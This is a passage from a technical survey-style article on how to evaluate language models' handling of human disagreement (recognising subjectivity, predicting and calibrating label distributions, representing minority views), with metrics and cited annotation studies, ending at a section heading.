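Prediction (D4) can apply to individual readers. If one of the 100 has marked earlier jokes about "shrill" women as hateful, a good model would predict the same answer again. A model that predicts "rude" for everyone would be right for the half of readers who chose "rude" and wrong for the rest.

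Calibration (D5) requires the weight a model gives each answer to match that answer's share. A model that gives the three answers weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent passes, but one that gives them 5, 90 and 5 percent fails, even though it includes every answer and correctly puts "rude" first.

Representation (D6) means that the model leaves nobody out. A model fails if it never mentions that some readers find the comment harmless. It can also fail if it includes all three views but predicts men's answers much better than women's. Khurana and colleagues count tests of whether a model works equally well for different demographic groups, as well as the tests for missing views that the phrase "all perspectives" suggests.

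At the last step, D7, the chatbot could tell the moderator that the answer depends partly on who the target was. It might add that, if a stranger wrote the comment about a woman, most people would find it at least rude and some would call it hateful because it mocks her as a woman. This two-sentence answer would let the moderator act. The chatbot would fail if it produced a page of percentages by age and gender, or if it replied only "not hateful", even after predicting all 100 readers correctly.

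### Whether a model must find reasons before it predicts

The properties are ordered from recognising subjectivity to predicting judgments and then expressing them. Khurana and colleagues want researchers to test how early failures affect later steps, for example how well a model that misunderstands the reasons for disagreement (D3) predicts judgments (D4). They concede that the order can change. With the Kermit comment, a chatbot might sensibly ask the moderator whose voice it was before predicting anything, which would put part of D7 before D4.

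Recognising subjectivity (D1) can also come after prediction. If a model predicts that readers will split 30, 50 and 20, it evidently predicts disagreement, so an evaluator may not need to test for that separately. But the same split can have different causes, so D2 still needs its own test. Inferring D1 this way isn't always safe either, because Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model may spread its probability over several answers when it is uncertain, without any evidence that people disagree.

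A model can also predict judgments without identifying the reasons for them. Orlikowski and colleagues' model made better predictions when given an annotator's ID number, which by itself contains no information about why that annotator finds a text offensive.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared people's and models' reasons for moral judgments. They gave 500 short moral questions to several language models and to human annotators, three for each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority answer 88 to 89 percent of the time, but often chose different reasons from the same list. In one question, someone is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators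 said the theft was irrelevant to the toll, while every model said the excuse was morally wrong. Across all questions about excuses, "irrelevant" was the annotators' most common reason, at 38 percent, while these three models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time.

These results concern the reasons models give, which may differ from what produced their answers. Matching a majority is also easier than predicting a whole range of judgments. Still, the study shows that good agreement on the final answer does not imply a pass on D3.

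*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) estimates which facts influenced each decision instead of relying on stated reasons. It describes 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases on the right to a fair trial using 45 yes-or-no features, such as whether there had been problems with delay or legal counsel. It then estimates how much weight the court and each of ten models gave to every feature. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also agreed with its decisions more often, with a correlation of 0.85. Some of this correlation is expected, because the paper estimates the weights from the decisions themselves, and two decision-makers who usually agree will tend to have similar weights.

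Weller and Barkett tested five models on historical German credit decisions. The models' accuracy was close to chance, and the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.36 when they left out one model. The credit data also show why a model should be able to identify people's reasons without adopting them. The lenders gave noticeable weight to applicants' sex, marital status and foreign-worker status, so a model that faithfully copied the lenders' reasoning might also copy discrimination.

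There is some evidence that reasons help with prediction. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) reports that minority labels often become systematic once researchers group them by the values behind them, and that models trained with such groups predict those labels better. This supports placing D3 before D4 and D6. However, a model can reason at length without finding people's reasons. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 set-ups across three tasks. Prompting ordinary chat models to think step by step helped them predict disagreement, but models trained to reason toward answers that a computer can check became worse at it, possibly because training on questions with one correct answer teaches a model to look for a single answer to every question.

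A model that predicted the labels perfectly would still miss some of the variation in people's reasons. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) gave five annotators a natural language inference task, in which they judged each statement against a written description of a scene. The same annotators later judged each statement against a photograph of the scene, and they explained their answers both times. Riedler and colleagues examined 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 of these pairs, the annotator had kept the same label but changed the reason.

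The experiment also complicates the idea of identifying ambiguous input (D2) by adding information and seeing whether people then agree. With the photograph, disagreement fell on 63 of the 225 items but rose on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. This is not a clean test of missing context, because the photograph replaced the description instead of adding to it. But new information can evidently raise new questions. Learning that the Kermit comment appeared under a speech would rule out the friend with a sore throat, but it might start an argument about whether public speakers should expect rougher treatment.

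D3 therefore matters for a chatbot even where it doesn't improve prediction. The moderator who wants to know why some people find the comment hateful needs an explanation, which an ID number can't provide.

### Whether prediction, calibration and representation are separate

A model that predicted everyone's judgments perfectly would also get the frequency of each judgment right and leave out no view, so prediction (D4) would then include calibration (D5) and representation (D6). Khurana and colleagues acknowledge that a common measure of D4, the distance between a model's distribution and the human one, already captures calibration.

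Real models make mistakes, however, and can do well on one of the three while failing another. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of people in one group and 20 percent in the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups would still correctly predict that half of the whole population prefers A, but its estimate for each group would be off by 60 percentage points. It would pass a test of D5 on the whole population and fail a test of D4 on either group.

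An average can hide poor predictions for a minority in the same way. If a model is right 85 percent of the time for nine in ten annotators and 45 percent of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is 81 percent. This may be common, since *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) offers evidence that such models may have more trouble predicting people with unpopular opinions.

A small error in the frequencies also doesn't guarantee that every view is present. For the Kermit comment, suppose one model predicts 40 percent "hateful", 60 percent "rude" and no "harmless" answers, while another predicts 30, 30 and 40 percent, respectively. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the readers' actual split, which means that each puts 20 percent of the answers in the wrong place, but only the first omits a view that one reader in five holds.

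The three desiderata are therefore easiest to distinguish if each has a different target. D4 can cover whether the model predicts the judgments of particular people or groups, D5 whether it matches the overall shares of judgments in a population, and D6 which views or groups it serves worst. Wu and Bodhwani likewise distinguish steerable, distributional and Overton pluralism, and warn that success at one does not establish success at the others.

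They also require specifying whose judgments count, which the seven names leave open. The 30–50–20 split might hold for the forum's members but not for the country or for the women on the forum. Until an evaluator names the population, D4, D5 and D6 have no definite right answer.

D5 and D6 can also conflict. If a chatbot gives each view space in proportion to its support, a view that 2 percent of people hold gets almost none. Giving every view equal space protects that minority, but the result depends on how someone counts the views. If the chatbot lists "hateful because it mocks women" and "hateful because it humiliates someone in public" separately, the "hateful" side gets twice the space even though nobody's opinion has changed.

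### When representing everyone makes an answer worse

Representation (D6) often conflicts with expression (D7), because including more views makes a chatbot's answer longer. A short answer can fit three views of the Kermit comment, but not a dozen views of a contested law. A reader who gives up halfway through a long answer gets fewer perspectives than a shorter one would have given them. But if the chatbot shortens the answer by dropping the rarest views, it leaves out the ones D6 is meant to protect.

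The two desiderata may also concern different people. D7 is about the experience of the user, here the moderator, who might be happiest with a quick verdict. The woman whose voice the writer mocked also has a stake in the answer, but she isn't in the conversation and won't rate it. If developers measured D7 only by user satisfaction, they could reward one-sided answers that most users like, much as preference training does.

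A developer can reduce the conflict by spreading the views over more than one reply. Sorensen and colleagues apply Overton pluralism to a set of responses as well as to a single response that combines them. A chatbot could start with a brief summary, say that other views exist, and explain them if the user asks. This helps only if users ask. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend studying real interactions to find out whether people can discover the alternatives, because comparing isolated answers with survey data cannot show this.

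Trying to meet the other desiderata can also make D7 harder to meet. A chatbot that asks for context whenever an input is slightly ambiguous will satisfy D2 but irritate its users. Explaining a disagreement by age or gender may be accurate on average, but a user from one of those groups may reasonably object to being told what people like them think.

### Which properties an application needs, and how to test them

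Khurana and colleagues accept that some applications need only some of the seven properties. A model used to simulate a survey needs good prediction and calibration, but not a pleasant conversational style. A filter that enforces a platform's written policy has little need to represent the full range of opinion on each comment, but it should recognise missing context so that it can pass unclear cases to a person. The moderator's chatbot comes closest to needing all seven. Evaluators would therefore have to decide before testing which properties the application needs, since a low score on D7 matters little for a survey simulator.

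Khurana and colleagues also suggest directions for developing concrete tests but leave the work to others. Several choices remain, including how closely a model must match people's judgments to pass. Suppose a model predicts that 35 percent of readers will call the Kermit comment hateful, when 30 of the 100 readers did. If those readers were a random sample, the share in the wider population could plausibly be between about 21 and 39 percent, so the model's prediction may be correct. Many datasets have ten or fewer annotators for each text, which would make the range much wider, and a test of calibration on a single comment could then detect only very large errors.

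## Recognising that a judgment is contested, and why

Before a chatbot can describe several views of a comment, it has to recognise that people would judge the comment differently (D1), whether this is because they lack information or hold different views (D2), and what exactly divides them (D3). D1 is the easiest to score, because any dataset that keeps each annotator's label shows which items people disagreed on.

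### Predicting disagreement from the text

In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to predict annotator disagreement from the text alone. They measured disagreement in two ways. The binary measure is 1 if at least one annotator disagrees with the majority, and 0 otherwise. The continuous measure is the share of annotators outside the majority, so a comment with six "offensive" and four "not offensive" labels scores 0.4. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the contested items and wrongly flags few others. For the continuous measure, Wan and colleagues grouped the predictions into intervals before computing F1.

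| What annotators judged | Binary version | Continuous version |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of social media posts | 61.5 | 66.0 |
| How widely people share a social norm | 0.0 | 52.3 |
| Which of two actions is less ethical | 0.0 | 34.2 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 74.9 | 11.8 |
| Politeness of requests | 55.9 | 56.8 |

The two zeros mean that the model predicted agreement for every item. On the social norms data, its reported error implies that about 90 percent of the items were contested. Always answering "contested" would have given an F1 score of about 95, so the zero suggests that training failed. It also means that a high F1 score is not informative unless it is compared with that baseline.

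The binary version also depends on how many annotators a project hires. If one reader in ten would object to a comment, the chance that at least one annotator objects is 27 percent with three annotators and 65 percent with ten. The same comment can therefore count as agreed in one dataset and contested in another.

For two of the datasets, Wan and colleagues could add the annotators' demographic details. Listing the whole group's details did not help, but adding one annotator's details at a time raised the continuous score on offensiveness from 66.0 to 85.6 and left the score on social norms roughly unchanged. The gain is hard to interpret because this set-up repeats each text once per annotator, always with the same disagreement score. If copies of a text ended up in both the training and the test data, the model could have memorised the answer.

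They also tried to find out whether a disagreement came from the text or from the particular people who labelled it. They paired each text with 140 invented annotator profiles and checked how much the predicted disagreement changed. "It is understandable to want to spend holidays with family" had a disagreement score of 0.5 in the original data, but its predicted score averaged 0.04 across the profiles, which suggests that the original annotators were unusual. However, no real people with those profiles judged the sentence, so the model may have been wrong.

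A developer can also use a model's own uncertainty to detect contested items. Khurana and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Homayounirad and colleagues that uses F1 to score how well subjective input is recognised, and another by Alies and colleagues that uses the model's uncertainty to estimate how ambiguous a label is. The second approach needs no separate classifier, but a model can be uncertain for reasons other than ambiguity.

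### Why raters of chatbot answers disagree

Disagreement is also common in the data that developers use for preference training. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people compared or scored pairs of chatbot answers. After setting aside pairs on which raters had only slight preferences, it found that raters still disagreed about the better answer in 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

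Three of the researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes more than one for a pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38 percent of the MultiPref disagreements and 44 percent of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting, such as lists and headings, contributed to 20 and 32 percent respectively. In about a fifth of cases the request was unclear. For example, when one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described what such a server does and the other began to act like one. Mistakes in the answers contributed to 14 and 24 percent, because some raters missed them or cared less about them.

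The disagreements in these datasets therefore reflect a mix of missing information, differing tastes and error. Conflicts of values are less common than the word "preference" might suggest. Disputes about whether the model should have refused for safety reasons appeared in 16 percent of the MultiPref sample and in none of the HelpSteer2 sample. A model trained on this data to detect disagreement would mostly learn to recognise answers that some people find too long.

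Zhang and colleagues next tested reward models, which learn from such comparisons to score answers during preference training. A standard reward model gives each answer one number. It can only represent disagreement among raters over which of two answers is better by giving both similar scores, but it would also give similar scores to two answers that everyone finds equally good.

The detection score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's.

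Their alternative gives each answer an average reward *μ* and a spread *σ*. It treats a pair as contested when the averages are close relative to the spreads, using the score

|*μ*A − *μ*B| − λ(*σ*A + *σ*B)

where a lower value means more likely disagreement and λ sets how much the spreads count. This version reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted raters' preferences about as well as before. A related model that predicts the whole range of helpfulness scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These are modest results, but they show that some of the information about disagreement is available in the answers and that the usual training discards it.

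AI judges, the language models developers use to compare other models' answers, had a similar weakness. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner in 73 percent of the pairs on which raters agreed and in 76 percent of those on which raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Naming a winner can be reasonable even when raters disagree, since a majority may still prefer one answer. But a developer who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the raters disagreed.

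The verdicts also consistently favoured answering over refusing or asking for clarification. When raters were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the complying answer won 68 percent of the time and lost 18 percent. For unclear requests, answers that covered several readings averaged 8.5 points out of 10, and those that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.9. Relying on such a judge would therefore discourage a developer from building a model that asks. The reward models and judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

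### Sorting disagreements by hand

To test D2 and D3, evaluators need to know why people disagreed about each item. Usually, experts look at the items and assign causes. In 2022, Jiang and de Marneffe built a taxonomy of the language features that allow different interpretations in natural language inference, such as implicatures (things a sentence suggests without stating) and words with several senses. In 2023, Sandri and colleagues sorted disagreements about offensive language into four groups: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. According to Xu and Jurgens, subjectivity was the most common.

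These groups fit well with the distinction between error, ambiguous input and polyphonic input. "Ambiguity" and "missing information" both fall under ambiguous input. But someone has to infer the cause of a disagreement from the text and the labels, and may infer it wrongly.

Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) checked this in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* by asking annotators to explain each label as they gave it. The causes the researchers assigned from these explanations agreed poorly with the linguists' earlier coding (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30). In about 13 percent of cases, annotators chose the same label but understood the text differently.

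Experts also disagree about why a judgment is contested. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), two researchers with training in computational linguistics marked items from four tasks as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.47 for language inference, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora (here, judging whether an expression refers to something). When experts agree this little, a model that does not match their labels has not necessarily failed D2.

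More specific questions may be easier to answer. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, asked annotators to mark the inappropriate words in online posts and the targets of any toxic statements. Disagreement was especially high when the target was not human. Annotators also disagreed about words that are acceptable only in some contexts. These markings show where in a post annotators disagree, which is much of what a model must identify for D3.

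In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) propose that language inference systems should detect ambiguity and classify its type before choosing a label. The proposal is difficult to test because, as they acknowledge, researchers lack datasets labelled for ambiguity and its subtypes.

### Asking models for the readings of a sentence

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of naming causes by asking annotators to write out each reading. Their benchmark, AmbiEnt, contains 1,645 pairs of sentences, about 35 percent of which are ambiguous in a way that changes the answer. For most of the pairs, a language model wrote candidate sentences, two linguistics students independently labelled them and rewrote each ambiguous sentence once per reading, and one of the researchers merged their work. For example, "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" could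 mean that he ignores her advice in order to follow his dreams, or that she advised him to follow them.

Liu and colleagues used this material for three tests:

- **Producing readings.** The model had to rewrite the sentence once for each reading and say what followed from it. Crowd workers accepted 32 percent of the answers from GPT-4, the best model. By a comparable standard, they accepted about 90 percent of the linguists' rewrites.
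- **Recognising readings.** The model judged statements such as "this may mean" and "this can only mean", followed by one of the readings. GPT-4 was right 63 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50 percent.
- **Expecting either reading.** The researchers checked whether text that continues one reading surprised the model more than it should when the model had seen only the ambiguous sentence. FLAN-T5, an older model that did poorly on the other tests, ranked the true readings above a false one for 81 percent of sentences. Guessing would give 33 percent.

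GPT-4's answers to the recognition test often contradicted one another. For 76 percent of pairs of readings, GPT-4 accepted that the sentence might mean either one, but also that it could *only* mean the first and that it could *only* mean the second. Counting only the correct "may mean" answers would have greatly overstated GPT-4's ability to recognise ambiguity.

The first test may be too easy to pass. Some models repeated the sentence and added "and therefore does follow his dreams" or the opposite. Crowd workers sometimes accepted such a rewrite because it allows only one reading, although it doesn't show which words caused the ambiguity. A stricter test of D3 would require the model to identify those words.

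All these scores are from 2023, when GPT-4 was new, so they are a poor guide to current models. The benchmark has also been public since then, so newer models may have seen its answers in training. The test designs are still useful, particularly the check for contradictory answers, which evaluators could repeat with new sentences.

AmbiEnt covers only ambiguous input. A comparable test for polyphonic input would require a model to explain why readers who understand a comment in the same way disagree about it. Evaluators would need real readers' reasons to compare with the model's answers.

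### Separating errors from views

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used annotators' reasons for their labels to find labelling errors. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences for natural language inference and wrote one sentence to explain each label. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

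By this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels, or 15 percent, were errors. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed explanations that their own writers rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of this rise is automatic, because labels that few people support are the most likely to be removed. But after the first check, the average item still had 1.5 labels that at least one annotator still supported, so mistakes explained only part of the disagreement.

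The rule treats a change of mind as an admission of error, which it may not be. For example, one text said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. One annotator first thought this contradicted "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5" but later rejected their own explanation, so the rule counted the label as an error. Two of the other three annotators found the explanation sensible. An annotator with an unusual view could similarly give it up after reading three opposing explanations, without having misread anything.

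Weber-Genzel and colleagues then asked whether software could find the errors without a second round. GPT-4 rated how well each explanation supported its label, and 46 of the 100 labels it rated worst were errors. The other annotators' judgments did about as well, with 47. The 54 valid labels on GPT-4's list are more worrying, because at least 43 of them came from items with more than one valid label. Deleting all 100 to clean the data would have removed nearly as many legitimate alternatives as errors.

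Rare labels are wrong more often than common ones, so counting how many annotators chose each label also worked fairly well for finding errors. Of the 100 least popular labels, 42 were errors.

Asking annotators for explanations is expensive, and existing datasets rarely contain them. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, offer a statistical method that needs only the labels and a group for each annotator, such as an age band. It assumes that each group has one true label for each item. An annotator pays attention and gives the group's label with probability *θ*, and otherwise picks a label by habit or at random. The method estimates each annotator's *θ* and each group's labels together by finding the values that best fit the dataset.

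Suppose three older annotators call "I hate boomers" hateful and two younger ones do not. If everyone pays attention 90 percent of the time and otherwise flips a coin, each annotator gives their group's label 95 percent of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. A method that assumes one true label for everybody weighs three votes against two and gets odds of 19 to 1 for "hateful", so it treats both younger annotators as careless. NUTMEG estimates the younger group's label separately. Two votes for "not hateful" and none against give odds of 19 × 19, or 361 to 1, that this is the group's view.

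In simulated data, NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that allows only one true label. But NUTMEG needs enough annotators from each group. With five labels per item, it recovered 92 percent of the views of a group that made up 30 percent of annotators. For a group of 10 percent, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well.

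On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than models trained on majority votes or on the raw labels, but for offensiveness the choice of method made no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the groups did not differ systematically in how they judged offensiveness. This fits the earlier finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that demographic details add little when a model predicts the labels of new annotators.

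Assuming one view per group also recreates the original problem within each group. If a third younger annotator finds "I hate boomers" hateful, NUTMEG will probably attribute the label to inattention, even if that person thought about it carefully. VariErr would protect this annotator's label, because the annotator could later confirm the explanation for it, but this requires a second round of work.

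### The same person, two weeks later

Another way to look for noise is to ask the same people the same question twice. Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 items from each of four tasks, choosing ones on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and had 16 crowd workers label them twice, two weeks apart.

| Task | Two people agree | One person repeats the label |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
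| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Language inference | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% |

When labelling offensive language, two people disagreed 32 percent of the time, and one person labelling the same item twice gave different answers 26 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement in a dataset like this may therefore come from people who would answer differently on another day. Lasting differences between people must explain the gap between the two figures, which was small for offensiveness and largest for language inference. If judgments of offence mainly reflected fixed personal views, one would expect the opposite.

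The study is small, and its contested items probably exaggerate the effect. Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since a person may be torn over a borderline joke. Still, we can't reasonably expect a model to predict a person's labels more reliably than that person repeats them.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeated labels would also separate the types of subjectivity. If people disagree with one another but each repeats the same answer, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be ambiguous or difficult. But repeat agreement did not differ between items that the experts had marked as subjective and items they had marked as ambiguous. The experts barely agreed on those labels, so the experiment could hardly have confirmed the idea even if it were correct.

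*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that annotators who could choose several labels chose only one in 83 percent of their responses. People often settle on one reading without noticing another. Someone who always takes "married" to mean "married to each other" will give the same label every time, so an ambiguous sentence will look like a matter of opinion.

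### What a model's uncertainty can show

Researchers commonly divide a model's uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from sources such as ambiguous inputs or noisy labels, and remains however much the model learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and more training data can reduce it.

One way to estimate the two is to train several copies of a model and compare their answers. The measure is entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which for two possible answers runs from 0 bits when a model is certain to 1 bit when it gives each a probability of 50 percent. The estimate uses this relation:

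entropy of the average answer = average entropy of each copy + disagreement among the copies

If every copy of the model gives "hateful" a probability of 50 percent, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If half the copies give it 100 percent and the other half give it 0 percent, the average is still 50 percent and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

Khurana and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty could help to identify ambiguous input, but say that measuring uncertainty due to polyphony remains difficult. Ambiguity and polyphony are hard to separate because both contribute to aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose readers split evenly over the ambiguous "I will take this b\*tch out" and over the polyphonic "I hate boomers". A model that has learned both splits perfectly gives each label a probability of 50 percent, so its entropy is 1 bit for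 both sentences, and every copy of the model gives the same probabilities. Random labelling errors can raise the entropy in the same way.

A model's low uncertainty isn't reliable evidence that people agree, because training on majority labels or raters' preferences can make the model certain about comments that divide people.

### Adding the missing context

A better test would change the input and observe what happens. Evaluators would first collect labels for a text on its own. They would then supply the missing facts, in several versions if more than one situation is plausible, and collect labels from new annotators who had not seen the original. A convenient measure of disagreement is the probability that two randomly chosen annotators give different answers:

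*d* = 1 − Σ *p*²

where each *p* is the share of annotators who chose one of the answers. The quantity of interest is the drop in *d* when the context is added, averaged over the versions.

If people split evenly on "I will take this b\*tch out", *d* is 0.5. If 95 percent agree once they learn that the speaker is holding a dog's lead, and 95 percent agree on the opposite answer once they learn that the speaker is threatening a woman, *d* falls to about 0.1 in each case. Information about the speaker might not change *d* for "I hate boomers". For "Wow, they are such a great community", *d* could start at 0.5, then fall to 0.04 if the speaker is sincere but only to 0.42 if the speaker is sarcastic. The average of 0.23 shows that the sentence is both ambiguous and polyphonic, and the separate values show that people still disagree mainly about the sarcastic reading.

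The evaluators would give the model the same versions and compute *d* from the probabilities it assigns to each answer. To pass D2, the model's disagreement should drop on the same items where people's does, and by similar amounts. A model whose uncertainty about "I hate boomers" drops when it is given any information about the speaker is treating a difference of opinion as missing information. Some versions should add an irrelevant fact, such as the day of the week, to check whether any extra text makes the model more certain. A chatbot that is certain about everything would show no drop, so evaluators might instead ask it to estimate how many readers would choose each answer.

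The test also needs some annotators to label the same items more than once, because context cannot remove disagreement that comes from carelessness or wavering. And *d* can rise when new facts raise new questions, as it did for many items when Riedler and colleagues replaced written descriptions with photographs.

Liu and colleagues have run parts of this test on ambiguous sentences. People's agreement rose sharply once each reading was spelled out. They also tested smaller, specially trained models on both the original and the clarified sentences. The best model gave exactly the right set of labels for 44 percent of all items, and for 38 percent when it also had to get every clarified version right. These scores measure whether the labels were correct, not whether clarification reduced the model's uncertainty. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, also has no items chosen because people who understand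 them still disagree.

*Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) comes close to the model's part of this test. It compares a model's entropy on an input and on a disambiguated version, and classifies the input as ambiguous if the entropy falls by more than a set amount. It aims to find what is ambiguous to the model, regardless of whether people find it ambiguous. Neither study compares the two drops item by item on a mixture of ambiguous and polyphonic texts, and Khurana and colleagues found no explicit test of D2 in the 64 papers they reviewed. Hate speech would be a natural place to start, since moderators can often recover the thread and author that a dataset omits.

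## Predicting how human judgments are distributed

A model can correctly predict that people will disagree about a comment but be wrong about the share who hold each view. For example, it may predict that 80 percent of readers will find the comment offensive when only 20 percent do. Prediction (D4) and calibration (D5) concern these shares. When people choose from fixed options, evaluators can compare the model's probability for each option with the soft label. They first have to decide how to measure the difference and how to obtain the model's probabilities.

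### Distances between distributions

Let *p* be the share of annotators who chose an option and *q* the share the model predicts. The sums below run over all the options.

**Cross-entropy**, −Σ *p* log₂ *q*, where *p* is the share of people who chose each answer and *q* is the probability the model gave it, falls as the model gives more probability to the answers people choose. Its lowest possible value is the entropy of the human answers, which is zero only if everyone agrees. This makes scores on different items hard to compare. If readers split 60 to 40 and a model predicts exactly that, its cross-entropy is 0.97 bits. If all readers agree and the model gives their answer only 60 percent, its cross-entropy is 0.74 bits, a better score for a much worse prediction. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the second in a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements, used cross-entropy.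 For the third, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with distance measures, citing work by Rizzi and colleagues on cross-entropy's counterintuitive behaviour.

**Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence**, Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*), removes this problem by subtracting the entropy of the human answers from the cross-entropy, so a perfect prediction always scores 0. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) interprets it as the extra surprise from using the model's distribution in place of the human one. KL divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that even one annotator chose, so a single misclick can make a dataset's average infinite. Swapping *p* and *q* also changes the result. With the model's distribution as the reference, leaving out a human answer raises the score much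 less.

**Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence** averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2. It is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1 bit. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is larger for the same prediction.

**Total variation distance** is ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|, the share of answers that a prediction puts in the wrong place. Manhattan distance is the same sum without the ½, so it is twice as large.

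The measures can rank errors very differently from accuracy. Suppose that 60 percent of readers call a comment offensive and 40 percent do not:

| Model's prediction | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | JS divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40–60 | 1.09 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 98–2 | 2.28 | 1.30 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 100–0 | infinite | infinite | 0.24 | 0.40 |

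Accuracy counts the 40–60 prediction as wrong and the last two as right, but all four measures put 40–60 closer to the human answers than the last two. Between the last two rows, moving the final 2 percent makes KL divergence infinite but barely changes total variation.

None of these measures accounts for the order of the options. Suppose everyone rates a remark 1 on a six-point sarcasm scale. A model that puts all its probability on 2 and one that puts it all on 6 both have a total variation distance of 1 from the human ratings. The **Wasserstein distance**, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the amount of probability times the number of steps it moves. It is 1 for the first model and 5 for the second. Its maximum grows with the length of the scale, so scores from different scales are not comparable,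 and it requires options with a natural order.

**Soft F1** adapts the familiar F1 score to shares. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, derive new measures from fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong to a set to a degree. The standard fuzzy overlap between a human share of 0.6 and a predicted share of 0.4 is the smaller number, 0.4. Adding the overlaps over all items and options gives:

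soft micro F1 = 2 Σ min(*p*, *q*) / (Σ *p* + Σ *q*)

If each annotator chooses exactly one option, soft micro F1 equals 1 minus the average total variation distance, so it adds nothing to that measure. It is more useful when annotators may choose several labels and the shares can add up to more than 1. Kurniawan and colleagues compared six measures across six datasets and concluded that soft micro F1 is one of the best. In a 2025 preprint of the study, they also asked experts to pick the predicted distribution they preferred from each pair. Soft micro F1 matched these preferences best, but the correlation was modest, so none of the measures tested fully captures what people consider a good prediction.

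These measures are usually averaged over a dataset, and a small average can hide items where the prediction leaves out a minority answer. In *Approximately Correct Label Distribution Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues add that existing measures are not sensitive enough to subtle changes in a distribution to distinguish good methods from slightly better ones.

### Predicting which items divide people

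Some evaluators compare only the amount of disagreement. For **entropy correlation**, they compute the entropy of the human answers and of the model's prediction for each item, then correlate the two across items. With two options, they can use the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), instead of entropy.

A high correlation shows that a model can identify contested items, which is closer to recognising subjectivity (D1) than to predicting judgments. Suppose 20 percent of readers call a comment hateful and a model predicts 80 percent. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in both cases, so the model gets the majority judgment wrong even though it predicts the right amount of disagreement.

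The correlation can also be perfect when the model badly underestimates disagreement on every item. Ni and colleagues give the example of two items with human shares of 0.4 and 0.5, for which a model predicts 0.1 and 0.2. The second item has the higher variance under both the human shares and the predictions, so the correlation is perfect even though each prediction is 0.3 too low.

Evaluators still need the correlation as well as a distance, because predictions with a smaller average error can put items in the wrong order. In another of their examples, the human shares for two items are 0.33 and 0.40. Predictions of 0.40 and 0.33 are off by 0.07 on average, and predictions of 0.15 and 0.40 are off by 0.09, but only the second pair puts the items in the right order. The order matters to a moderation team that can send only the most contested posts to a person.

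### Why ordinary calibration fails

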